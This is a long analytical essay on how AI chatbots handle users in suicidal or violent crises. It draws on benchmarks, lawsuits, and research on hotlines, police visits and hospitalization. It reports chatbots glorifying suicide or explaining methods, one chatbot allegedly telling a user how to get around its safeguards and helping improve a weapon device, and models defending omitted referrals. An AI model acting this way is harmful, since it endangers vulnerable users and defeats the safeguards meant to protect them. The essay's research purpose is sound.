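The first two replies would read the same if she had written about a divorce. The third uses what she said about her life. In the fourth, the chatbot asks for more information before deciding how far to escalate. If she answered that she had been saving up her mother's pills, the chatbot should urge her to call someone immediately.

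Asking people about suicide does not reliably reveal who is in danger. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* cites a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental-health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. A cautious company could reasonably give the woman a crisis number even after she says she has no plan, but the number becomes boilerplate if she gets no other help.

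A chatbot can also refuse a request without refusing to talk. If she asked which pills would kill her painlessly, the chatbot should not tell her, but it could still ask what had happened that day.

### The claim that chatbots avoid crises to limit liability

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some companies choose refusals and standard hotline referrals to protect themselves from legal and reputational trouble. They write that some major systems are "engineered to minimize engagement with users who appear to be in crisis". They would rather have chatbots act like teachers or clergy trained to keep a person talking and help them find support.

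Kaveladze and colleagues conclude that chatbots readily answer a low-risk question such as "How do I feel less sad?" but respond to "How do I die painlessly?" with a refusal or a hotline number. Their evidence is a single 2025 study by Ryan McBain and colleagues, who asked several chatbots 30 hypothetical questions about suicide.

That is weak support for the claim. Nobody wants a chatbot to answer the second question, so refusing it doesn't show that the chatbot avoids people in crisis. The test would have to show that the chatbot also declines to talk to someone like the exhausted woman.

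They offer no direct evidence of motive, such as internal documents or interviews with the people who wrote the policies. They also do not compare chatbots before and after a lawsuit. Their sources on the role of liability are an ethics paper about dangerous biological research and an article about AI and mental health.

The paper discloses its authors' interests in the matter. Seven of the fourteen worked for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, during at least part of the writing, and Microsoft Research supported the work. Two more work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention, and the paper recommends modeling chatbots on people with that kind of training. It also suggests a safe harbor, which would benefit Microsoft by shielding developers from liability if they follow agreed guidelines. Microsoft employees may well know why companies choose these replies, but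 the paper does not claim to draw on inside knowledge. Its account of the motive is plausible but still a hypothesis.

### What current tests find

Newer tests suggest that general-purpose chatbots now refuse less than Kaveladze and colleagues imply, but that generic referrals are common.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side. Three language models, one of them also among the 25 tested, judged each final reply against a checklist that a clinician had revised for that conversation, with more weight on the more important items. The median model earned 71.4% of the available weight, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4%. Replies that the clinicians prepared with the checklist in front of them earned 98.7%.

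The models did not give blanket refusals when a user was explicit about wanting to harm himself. They scored about the same with explicit users (70.7%) as with ambiguous ones (71.6%). They also rarely lectured users or said anything harmful. They did much worse at calming the situation, where the median model met only 46% of the criteria.

Rein and colleagues emphasize that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model clearly recognized the crisis, it missed at least one step toward outside help that the checklist called for. Most of these users still got a referral. Of 200 of the conversations that the researchers examined, 77% named a crisis line or emergency service, and only 5.5% never offered any route to human help. Most of the failures were incomplete or generic guidance. For example, a model would typically refer a user like the exhausted caregiver to 988 without mentioning respite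 care.

One model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a content filter. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of the most dangerous ones, in which the user was planning suicide.

Companion apps have a different problem, which is that they rarely give crisis referrals. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general-purpose models in 960 conversations with simulated suicidal users, each 20 turns long. A language model marked each reply for harmful and protective behavior. Coverage of crisis referrals was 82.9% for the general-purpose models and 5.4% for the companion apps.

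The companion apps also did active harm. Liao and colleagues found at least five instances of harmful behavior, such as glorifying suicide or explaining a method, in 92.5% of conversations with a Character.AI character presented as a therapist, compared with 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.3, a general-purpose model, reached 82.5% even though it recognized the crisis in 85% of its conversations. For users of these products, harmful responses are a much more serious problem than excessive hotline referrals.

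The researchers modeled their users on people in Singapore, where American rules on companion chatbots do not apply, so Character.AI may behave differently for users in California. They also rated only what the chatbot wrote, so they could have missed a crisis notice that an app displayed outside the conversation.

Both of these tests involve users who are fairly open about suicide. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, by researchers at Oxford, examines people who reveal distress in passing. In more than 7,400 scripted conversations, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with what is in the fridge. Over 21 messages the user also mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version all five signs come together in the last message, and in another they come one at a time. Two community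 mental health support workers set the minimum response they expected in each case, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and dealing with the user's safety. The table gives the share of replies that met their standard:

| Model | Signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
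| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Some of these failures were mild. When the signs were spread out, GPT-5.5 still gently suggested support, or did more, in 71% of conversations, but the support workers usually wanted a firmer response. The researchers also tested the models without the instructions and safety filters that companies add to their consumer products. Even so, a model that responds to 59% of users who list their troubles, but only 3% of those who mention the same troubles over an afternoon, misses many people.

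Two tests from 2025 used older models, so their scores are out of date. In *Between Help and Harm*, Adrian Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues selected about 2,250 messages from existing mental-health datasets and graded chatbots' replies on a five-point scale from harmful to appropriate. They criticized the chatbots for missing indirect signs of risk and for relying on formulaic default replies. *InvisibleBench* tested four models on conversations with people who care for a sick or disabled relative, and the best model detected fewer than half of the crises.

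### Which tests count over-escalation

None of the five tests gives over-escalation a score of its own. Their designs mostly rule it out:

- Every user in *DistressBench* is in distress about suicide or self-harm, so there is nobody for whom a referral would be a false alarm. The nearest thing to a penalty for overreacting is a set of criteria about moralizing. Longer replies also tend to score higher, and every checklist includes an item for a safety disclaimer.
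- Liao and colleagues list nine kinds of harmful behavior. Giving an unnecessary referral is not among them, and all of their simulated users are suicidal.
- The Oxford researchers count any reply at or above the expected strength as a pass. A model that dropped every task to tell the user to call emergency services would score 100%. They did run a version of the conversation with no signs of distress, which could reveal false alarms, but the pass rates leave it out.
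- *Between Help and Harm* uses one scale for all kinds of bad reply, so its scores can't separate a reply that did too much from one that did too little.
- *InvisibleBench* treats a missed crisis as an automatic failure and has no equivalent penalty for a needless alarm.

These researchers had good reason to look for missed cases first, since a missed case can be fatal. But the tests share the imbalance that critics see in liability law. A developer that trains or selects models to do well on these tests has no reason to prevent unnecessary referrals.

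The tests therefore can't show how often chatbots over-escalate. The study of Verily's crisis filter could measure false alarms because half of its messages were harmless. A similar test for chatbots would include messages from a bereaved brother, a crime novelist and a student who says her exam killed her, and would penalize referring them to a hotline.

Some of the apparent missed cases may also be justified restraint. Rein and colleagues showed models a reply that met a criterion their own reply had failed, and asked which was better to send. The models mostly chose their own. Where the missing item was a referral or other resource, they explicitly defended leaving it out 39.4% of the time. These defenses may simply be rationalizations, and Rein and colleagues leave that judgment to clinicians, who might also disagree. The Oxford paper describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated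 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some prioritized safety and others prioritized keeping the person engaged or cultural context.

### What users say they want

In *Seeking Late-Night Lifelines* (2025), Leah Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had turned to conversational AI during a mental health crisis. Many did so because they could not see a professional or feared burdening someone they knew. According to Kaveladze and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the survey, most respondents wanted all the help they could get, including suggestions of where else to turn, and worried less about the harm a chatbot might do.

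People in a crisis do not seem to resent being told where else to get help, at least as part of a conversation that helps them, which complicates the case against referrals. Their answers don't show that they would accept a standard message in place of that conversation. The sample is also small and probably includes few people who gave up on a chatbot after one cold reply.

In an earlier study, Steven Siddals and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots for their mental health. The participants described the chatbots as comforting, private and insightful, and wanted better safety guardrails. They were mostly talking about models that companies have since replaced.

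In a larger survey, the charity Mental Health UK polled 2,000 adults in late 2025, and 37% said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of those users, 66% found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11% of them said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. If these answers are accurate, a chatbot that refused every conversation about suicide would have protected some of these users but left others without help.

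### 1,800 refusals and 500 referrals

The Tumbler Ridge litigation has produced the largest count so far of chatbot refusals and referrals for a single user. A less redacted version of OpenAI's motion to dismiss became public on December 7, 2026. In it, according to IT之家, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Jesse Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively.

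Michigan Public (2026) reported that the first seven suits claim ChatGPT was a defective product that neither challenged the user nor directed her to seek real-world help. If OpenAI's count of referrals is right, the second part of that claim is false. OpenAI also cited referrals in the *Raine* case, where it counted more than 100, and Google has said that Gemini referred Jonathan Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times.

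A referral is useful evidence because it is easy to count. A lawyer can search a chat log for a crisis line's phone number and tell the judge how many times it appears. It would be much harder to prove that ChatGPT asked a good question or that a patient reply calmed someone down. A company that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to prefer replies that leave a clear record, whether or not they help the user most.

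The number of refusals can also help the plaintiffs. If ChatGPT refused the same person 1,800 times, they can ask why nobody treated that as a sign of danger. The refusals don't prove that any employee knew about her, but the more of them OpenAI cites, the easier it is to argue that someone should have looked.

IT之家's report also does not give the number of violent requests ChatGPT answered, so its refusal rate is unknown. The 1,800 refusals would be 90% of the total if Van Rootselaar made 2,000 such requests, but 9% if she made 20,000. Repeated refusals may partly reflect a user rephrasing a request until one version works.

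There is some evidence that this happened. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT called a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made "super cute" and later advised her how to make it work better, according to The Canadian Press. A few answers like these could matter more than hundreds of refusals. In her order on the chat logs, Judge Corley said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

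The plaintiffs also say that she used her second account for "mental health counseling and pseudo-therapy", Courthouse News reports. That could be true even with 500 referrals, since a chatbot can tell someone to see a therapist and then go on acting like one. It is hard to say whether it should have stopped, because continued support may help a lonely user but be bad for one who is also rehearsing a massacre.

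OpenAI's account of how she stopped using ChatGPT is also relevant to over-escalation. The plaintiffs claim an update in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI answers that she complained about the new version after receiving several safety replies in a row, that she said she would switch to other AI tools, and that her use then fell by more than 90%.

According to this account, the safety replies probably helped drive her away. That would be bad for most people who complain about a chatbot's caution, but in her case it may have been good, because she lost a tool that had allegedly helped with weapons. If she moved to another chatbot, though, the refusals only changed which company received her messages.

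The attack followed a few months later, so neither the refusals nor the referrals prevented it. The totals don't show whether they delayed it or made it less deadly, or whether she ever contacted any of the services that ChatGPT suggested. A company can produce a long record of caution about a user who still goes on to kill eight people. But the case is poor evidence about what referrals do for the far larger number of users who are a danger only to themselves, or to no one.

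### Other reasons for standard replies

Referrals have an obvious legal use for companies, but that does not prove companies adopted them for that purpose, and the timing is evidence against it. According to Adam Raine's parents, ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm in 2022, about two years before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated such suits. But if fear of liability were the main cause, we would expect the company to have become steadily stricter, and in 2024 it allegedly told ChatGPT to stay in the conversation rather than refuse.

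Statutes are now a more direct cause of crisis referrals than fear of liability. New York and California require companion chatbots to make these referrals, so a company would have to provide them even if it had no fear of a jury. These laws may also help explain the Oxford results. They apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but the users in that study mostly mentioned things like poor sleep and withdrawing from friends. The Oxford researchers suggest that a company can write, test and defend a policy for an explicit statement, but would find it harder to specify a reply to five scattered remarks.

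Bad publicity pushes companies in the same direction as lawsuits and usually comes with them. A newspaper story about a teenager's death can drive users away from a company even if the family never sues. Since the best-known suits were also front-page stories, it is hard to tell whether the lawsuit or the publicity changed a company's behavior.

Clinical advice is probably an important cause too. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts about how ChatGPT should handle sensitive conversations, and Anthropic works with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Clinicians often want chatbots to give a referral. In *DistressBench*, at least 713 of the 718 checklists include an item about resources. The drafting software included one in every checklist, but clinicians could delete items that didn't apply, and they almost never removed this one entirely. They wanted better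 referrals than the models gave, but showed no sign of wanting fewer.

The surveys of psychiatrists showed that clinicians can be defensive too. The Oxford researchers suggest that chatbots' responses may derive from the habits of mental-health services that focus on acute crises and on decisions staff can justify afterwards. If so, fear of blame would have shaped the chatbots' responses through the experts who advised on them, even if no company lawyer asked for a hotline number.

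Training can produce boilerplate without anyone intending it. Developers typically have people or other models grade a chatbot's replies, then adjust the chatbot to produce more of what scored well. Graders can check whether a reply mentions a crisis line more easily than they can judge whether a question was well timed. A model trained this way may learn to add the crisis line to any message that resembles the examples of distress in its training, including one about a brother's suicide ten years ago.

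The differences between models suggest that liability is not the main explanation for how they respond to distress. Character.AI faced the first prominent suicide suit and later settled it, yet its characters were among the products that seldom referred users to help. OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to the same courts, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 behaved very differently when distress emerged gradually. The Oxford researchers point to the companies' written guidelines, though they could not test whether these caused the difference. Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information a user would want, while OpenAI tells its models never to override what the user has requested.

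DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has less to fear from American juries than OpenAI does, so if liability drove referrals, its model should make fewer of them. But DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both at least suggested support in every conversation where signs of distress appeared together. When the signs were spread out, they did so in 68% and 71% of conversations, respectively. DeepSeek's model may have picked up this behavior from other companies' chatbots, or the company may be responding to Chinese rules, so the comparison doesn't settle whether liability drives referrals.

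Liability better explains why companies keep standard referrals than why they introduced them. Showing a hotline number costs little and helps a company comply with several statutes, and a lawyer can cite in court how many times the chatbot showed it. The coordinated suits in San Francisco could provide better evidence of motive, because each side can demand the other's internal documents. An email in which an OpenAI employee explained why ChatGPT should show the number more often would be more informative than any of the tests.

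## What escalation does to the people it is meant to protect

If fear of lawsuits only leads companies to show more people a hotline number, the harm may be slight. The harm is more serious if it leads to more police visits to people's homes or more people spending a week in a locked ward. Researchers know a fair amount about the effects of hotlines and hospitalization, less about those of police visits, and very little about those of alerts to family and friends.

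### Hotlines

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 adults who had called the US hotline while suicidal. Nearly 98% said the call had helped them, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves.

These figures probably overstate how much the hotline helps. Counselors invited callers to take part at the end of the call but did not invite anyone who needed emergency services, so the study leaves out people whose calls led to a police visit. It also has no comparison group, and some callers' crises would have passed anyway. Earlier surveys of people who used the hotline's online chat were less positive. Two thirds of suicidal users found the chat helpful, and nearly half felt less suicidal afterwards. Those results may be a better guide to what happens when a chatbot refers someone to a hotline,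 because that person is already typing.

Callers rated crisis line calls as more effective when the counselor listened, worked through their problems with them and discussed how to stay safe. A user who gets the number from a chatbot receives none of this unless they call.

It is less clear whether the hotline reduces deaths. In July 2022 the three-digit number 988 replaced a ten-digit one, and calls more than doubled. Vishal Patel and colleagues projected that 39,901 Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide through 2024 without the change, but 35,529 did, about 11% fewer (AJMC, 2026). Shastri (2026) reports in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* that England, which had no comparable new line, saw no similar fall.

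Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* reports that young adult suicides were 18% below the projection in the ten states where calls to 988 rose most, and about 11% below it in the ten where calls rose least. The difference is consistent with 988 preventing suicides, but the large drop in the states where calls rose least suggests that something else was also reducing them. States that promoted 988 may also have spent more on other prevention.

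Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, looked at states whose call centers had been missing the most calls and therefore had the most to gain. This is a more demanding test, because suicide falling everywhere would not be enough to make a state look successful. These states did answer more calls, but their suicide deaths did not detectably fall, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest short-run reduction. The hotline may comfort many people without much changing the number who die.

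A crisis service can only help people who contact it. In a 2019 trial on Koko, a peer-support app, Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock studied users whose posts suggested a crisis. Only 22% said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app suggested. A common reason for not using them was that users just wanted to chat. When the app asked what was holding users back and responded to it, reported use of crisis services rose by 23%, though fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up questions. No AI company appears to have published how many of its users call a hotline after seeing the number.

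Some people who call a crisis line hang up before they reach anyone. The US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences estimated in *Decreasing abandonment of calls to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* that a better automated menu would connect another 36,000 of about 5.9 million calls a year.

### Family and friends

The best evidence for involving people close to a suicidal person comes from a trial of teenagers leaving a psychiatric hospital. Cheryl King and colleagues had 223 of them nominate adults they trusted. Staff trained those adults and phoned them every week for three months. Another 225 teenagers received only the usual care. Between 11 and 14 years later, 2 of the teenagers who had nominated adults had died, from any cause, compared with 13 of those who received the usual care.

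The numbers are small, but the result is encouraging. It is also very different from texting someone's father that she may be suicidal, because the teenagers chose the adults and the adults knew what to do. Relatives and friends often say they lack the confidence and skill to help, according to *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022).

An unprepared relative can still save a life in an emergency, as Emma's father did when he reached her in time. That is a good reason to contact someone when a user is writing a suicide note, but a weaker one when a user merely seems low, because there is time to ask her first.

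A user's emergency contact may be the cause of her distress. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she wants to die because her husband hits her, and the company alerts him as her emergency contact. He now knows that she has been talking about him. The company may have no way to know that a contact is abusive, since people often hide abuse, even from doctors. In two American samples described in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, about 42% of those who had experienced abuse had withheld it from a clinician.

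Letting users choose their emergency contact reduces the risk that an alert will reach somewho might harm them, but doesn't remove it. A woman may have named her husband before he became violent, or while he was watching. An alert to a teenager's parents could reveal that he is gay if it includes what he wrote. Nobody appears to have measured how often alerts from technology companies go to the wrong person.

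### Police visits and rescue without consent

A crisis line can also send emergency services without the person's consent. In the United States, that often means the police. The federal agency that funds 988 has said fewer than 2% of calls lead to an emergency dispatch, including dispatches the caller agreed to. But the government expects 11 million contacts in a year, so even a 1% rate would mean 110,000 dispatches.

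Most callers in serious danger don't need to be rescued against their will. In 2016 Madelyn Gould and colleagues examined 491 calls in which counselors had judged the caller to be at imminent risk of suicide. The counselors got callers to help keep themselves safe in 76% of these calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter.

Police involvement in a mental health crisis can end in arrests, injuries or shootings, according to *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*. The Washington Post counted 178 cases between 2019 and 2021 in which American officers shot and killed the person they had been called to help. Officers answer far more calls than that, so a single visit is very unlikely to be fatal. But the United States has no reliable count of the injuries, or of the people who stopped asking for help because a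 visit frightened them.

Trans Lifeline, an American crisis line run by transgender people, does not call emergency services unless the caller agrees. Samaritans, the main British line, also generally follows the caller's wishes, except with children and people who cannot decide for themselves. Samaritans callers say they feel less alone and more hopeful afterwards, so a line can evidently help people without routinely overriding them. However, no study appears to have compared deaths among callers to lines with different policies.

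### Facebook's suicide alerts

Facebook was sending police to users' homes years before anyone proposed that AI companies should. After several people livestreamed their suicides in early 2017, it expanded its use of software to scan posts, comments and videos for signs of suicide risk. Trained reviewers read what the software or other users had flagged. According to Facebook (2018), they usually offered helpline numbers and prompts to contact a friend, and called the local authorities if the danger seemed imminent. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the previous year.

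For The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018), reporters obtained police reports on four cases:

- In South Carolina, a man was livestreaming a suicide attempt. Two other people had called the police but could not say where he was. Facebook gave them his phone's coordinates, and officers found him alive.
- In Massachusetts, Facebook called almost an hour after police first heard about a man who was livestreaming his suicide. He was already dead.
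- In Georgia, Facebook called after officers had already found a teenager at her home. She survived.
- In Ohio, a woman had posted that she would kill herself when she got home. She denied it to the officer who found her, but he told her she had to go to a hospital, either voluntarily or in custody.

Four cases cannot show how well the program worked. Even the Ohio visit may not have been a false alarm, since people in danger often deny it. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes a clearer false alarm. Alicia Raimundo had posted lyrics by an emo band, and an acquaintance, rather than software, mistakenly flagged the post as suicidal. Police came to her hotel room in New York, took away her sharp objects and stayed for two hours.

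Facebook said that, for privacy reasons, it did not track what happened after it called the police. It also refused to say how accurate its system was, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). So nobody outside the company could tell how many of the 3,500 people had been in danger, and the company could not have known much more.

A Facebook spokeswoman said the company had decided to "err on the side of" getting help to people quickly. No court had ruled that Facebook owed users a duty to protect, and Section 230 shielded it from many lawsuits over what users posted. Bad publicity and a wish to save lives were apparently enough to make it lean toward escalation.

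### Involuntary hospitalization

A call to the police can lead to involuntary hospitalization, and the causal evidence on hospitalization is much better. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied 16,630 psychiatric evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Emergency physicians there decide whether a person is dangerous because of mental illness. If they decide that the person is, a hospital can hold the person for up to five days, and a court can extend the stay. The physicians hospitalized 78% of the people they evaluated.

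Simply comparing people who were hospitalized with people who went home would be misleading, because physicians try to hospitalize those in the most danger. But several physicians are usually on duty, and whoever is free takes the most urgent case, so chance largely decides which physician a patient sees. Physicians near the lenient end of the range hospitalized 64% of their patients, while those near the strict end hospitalized 93%.

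To see how this reveals the effect of hospitalization, suppose a lenient physician and a strict one each evaluate 1,000 similar patients. The lenient one hospitalizes 640 and the strict one 930. Over the next three months, three more of the strict physician's patients die by suicide or overdose. If the physicians differ only in how readily they hospitalize, the extra hospitalizations must account for the extra deaths:

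3 extra deaths / 290 extra hospitalizations ≈ 1 percentage point.

Comparing physicians measures the effect of hospitalization only on "judgment calls", patients whom some physicians would hospitalize and others would not. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that these make up 43% of the people evaluated. The comparison cannot show what hospitalization does for clear emergencies, because a man who had just survived a serious suicide attempt, for example, would be hospitalized whichever physician he saw.

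For this group, hospitalization raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to 2.1%, and the risk of being charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%.

This may be partly because a hospital stay disrupts people's lives. Patients' earnings fell by $1,128 in the following quarter, about 19% of what those with jobs had been making. More of them used a homeless shelter for the first time in at least a year. They were no more likely to get outpatient care afterwards.

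The method assumes that physicians affect patients only by deciding whether to hospitalize them. If physicians who hospitalize less often are also better at calming people down or finding them help, some of the apparent harm of hospitalization comes from that difference in care. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot test the assumption directly. Their results also cover only first evaluations of adults under 65 in one county.

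Allegheny County hospitalizes an unusually large share of the people it evaluates, perhaps partly because a mentally ill man opened fire at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. Its borderline patients may therefore be in less danger than borderline patients elsewhere, who might benefit from being hospitalized. Emanuel and colleagues' *Frequently Asked Questions* about the study warns against concluding that all involuntary hospitalizations do more harm than good.

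Still, the result weakens the usual defense of over-escalation, that false alarms are acceptable if escalation saves a life. This defense holds only if escalation makes people in danger safer. If hospitalization made these patients more likely to die, placing a higher value on their lives strengthens the case against hospitalizing them.

### People who hide what they are thinking

Escalation can also harm people who are never reported, if fear of it stops them from asking for help. Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had at some time thought about suicide (*Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, 2025). The share who had hidden these thoughts from a clinician ranged from 7% in Taiwan to 48% in the United States.

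Fear of the consequences is one reason people hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. Blanchard and Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden such thoughts from their therapist, and 70% cited practical consequences outside therapy, chiefly involuntary hospitalization (*It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018)). Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled. McGillivray and colleagues surveyed 513 young Australians in treatment and found that 39% had never told their clinician about their suicidal thoughts, most commonly because they worried the disclosure would not stay confidential.

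Many of these people don't know what would happen. A student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* had left her home state for university and did not know the reporting laws where she now lived. She held back from her counselor because "I don't know what she'll do if I tell her". Blanchard and Farber suspect that clients often overestimate the risk of hospitalization. If so, clearly explaining when a therapist must act would lead some of them to speak, without any change in the law.

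But people also hide suicidal thoughts for reasons unrelated to reporting, so some would still hide them from a therapist who could never report anyone. In the two American samples, more than 70% of those who had withheld suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse or sexual assault from a clinician said they were embarrassed.

There is much less research on people who hide violent intentions, and the closest evidence concerns child sexual abuse. In the late 1980s Maryland began requiring psychiatrists to report such abuse when adult patients disclosed it in treatment. At a Johns Hopkins clinic for sexual disorders, Fred Berlin and colleagues found that these disclosures fell from about 21 a year to zero, and that the law did not help identify more abused children. These patients were admitting to serious crimes, so they had more to fear than a man who only fantasizes about hurting his boss. But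 the result fits Justice Clark's prediction in *Tarasoff* that patients would confide less.

Fear of being reported may deter more people from confiding in chatbots than in therapists. In a survey by Michiko Ueda-Ballmer of adults under 50, far more people named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support, Scientific American reports. If some of them prefer a chatbot because it won't call anyone, news of police referrals could drive them away. Each week, 1.2 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If such news led 1% of them to hide those signs, ChatGPT would miss the chance to help 12,000 people a week, and OpenAI would not be able to identify them in its data.

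### Attacks and deaths that early reporting prevented

Early reports do stop some attacks. In 2021 the US Secret Service published a study of 67 disrupted plots against American schools from 2006 to 2018. Friends and classmates were most often the ones who noticed and spoke up. Nobody can know how many plotters would have carried out an attack, but some had weapons and detailed plans.

Elyse Thulin and colleagues (2024) studied an anonymous tip line for schools in one southeastern state. The line received about 18,000 tips over four years and, according to the program's records, stopped six planned school attacks, or one for every 3,000 tips. Most of the other tips were not false alarms, since students also used the line to report problems such as bullying and self-harm. School staff could usually respond by talking to the student, so following up on a doubtful tip took little effort.

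Stopping a suicide attempt does more than postpone it. In 1978 Richard Seiden traced 515 people whom police officers and others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. In emergencies like these, sending help immediately is clearly right, even if the person at risk objects.

A police visit can also help if officers remove the means of suicide. Connecticut lets police temporarily take guns from people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2017) examined 762 of these removals and estimated that the law prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20. Most removals probably did not prevent a suicide, but the policy still looks worthwhile because losing a gun for some months is a minor harm compared with a death. The policy matters more as firearm suicides rise, and they have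 risen every year since 2019, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows*.

### Which mistakes are cheap

A needless hotline number takes a few seconds to read, and the user can ignore it. It becomes harmful if the chatbot gives the number and then stops talking to her, or shows it so often that she no longer notices it. Having an employee read a conversation also does fairly little harm if he closes the case, though the user loses some privacy.

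An alert to a contact is harder to judge, because nobody can take it back. If a user chose his sister as his contact and knows when the company will message her, a mistaken alert may lead to an awkward phone call. But an alert that reaches a user's abusive husband could put her in more danger.

A mistaken police visit may put someone through two unpleasant hours, as it did Raimundo, but a few such visits end in a death. An unnecessary stay in a psychiatric hospital always takes away the patient's freedom for a time, and she may also lose her job or home. An AI company cannot hospitalize anyone, but once it calls the police, it has no say in whether they take the user to a hospital. When it decides whether to call, it should therefore count some of the harm of hospitalization as well as the harm of the visit.

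## Ways to design a chatbot's response to risk

A well-designed chatbot would start by asking questions to find out how much danger the user is in, because a question does far less harm than an alert or a police visit. The company would send alerts and reports only when a user's answers justify them.

### Asking about the risk directly

A chatbot can respond to any remark that could signal danger with a direct question, such as "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" or "Do you think you might really hurt him?" Asking reveals nothing to anyone outside the conversation. If the user was joking, the conversation carries on. If she has suicidal thoughts but no plan, the chatbot keeps talking with her and suggests where else she could get help. If she has a plan and the means to carry it out, the chatbot urges her to contact someone immediately.

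In 2014 Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about suicide. This is evidence against some people's fear that asking could put the idea into someone's head. But researchers asked the questions in those studies, and people may react differently to software.

Questions are particularly useful when a user mentions violence. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) sometimes have violent thoughts that horrify them. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) lists "I imagine hurting people and it scares me" as an example of violent thoughts, but notes that such fear may come from anxiety or OCD. A chatbot could ask whether the user wants to act on the thoughts or is afraid of them, since it would be a bad mistake to report someone to the police for thoughts he fears.

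Asking users whether they are suicidal fails when they lie, as many do with clinicians. It can also become annoying if the chatbot asks in response to figures of speech such as "the traffic is killing me," where the question is as unnecessary as a hotline number.

### The community-helper model

The programs that Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to imitate teach lay people to recognize a crisis, engage with the person and connect them to support. Six principles from these programs carry over to chatbots:

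| Principle | What the chatbot would do |
|---|---|
| Investigate warning signs | Ask directly about risk and respond in proportion to the answer |
| Engage and connect | Stay supportive before and during a referral, without encouraging the user to rely on it too much |
| Facilitate referral | Work out the next step with the user, choosing help that is affordable and culturally familiar |
| Provide initial support | Offer to write a safety plan or practice a call to a crisis line |
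| Reduce stigma | Discuss mental health openly and not refuse difficult topics |
| Acknowledge limitations | Explain its limits and its privacy practices, and say that trained people are more reliable |

The third principle differs most from a standard hotline message. A user who wants to die because he is about to lose his apartment might get the number of a housing charity and help with what to say. Kaveladze and colleagues still want chatbots to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects.

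The evidence for training human helpers is mixed. Isaac and colleagues found in a 2009 review that training improved helpers' knowledge and skills, but little research had measured its effect on suicide. A chatbot also lacks some of a teacher's advantages, since it won't see the user in class the next day and may recommend a support group that has closed.

Role-play creates another problem. Kaveladze and colleagues imagine a teenager whose chatbot has spent months playing a zany alien. It would be jarring for the alien to suddenly start talking like a counselor, but inappropriate for it to handle a crisis in character. They suggest that designers work with users and clinicians to decide how the chatbot should respond.

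### Safety plans and prepared handovers

A safety plan is a short list that a suicidal person writes for later use. It covers their warning signs, things that calm them, people they can call, and ways to keep pills or guns out of reach. A chatbot could offer to help write one when a user has suicidal thoughts but isn't about to act on them. The user keeps the plan and decides who sees it.

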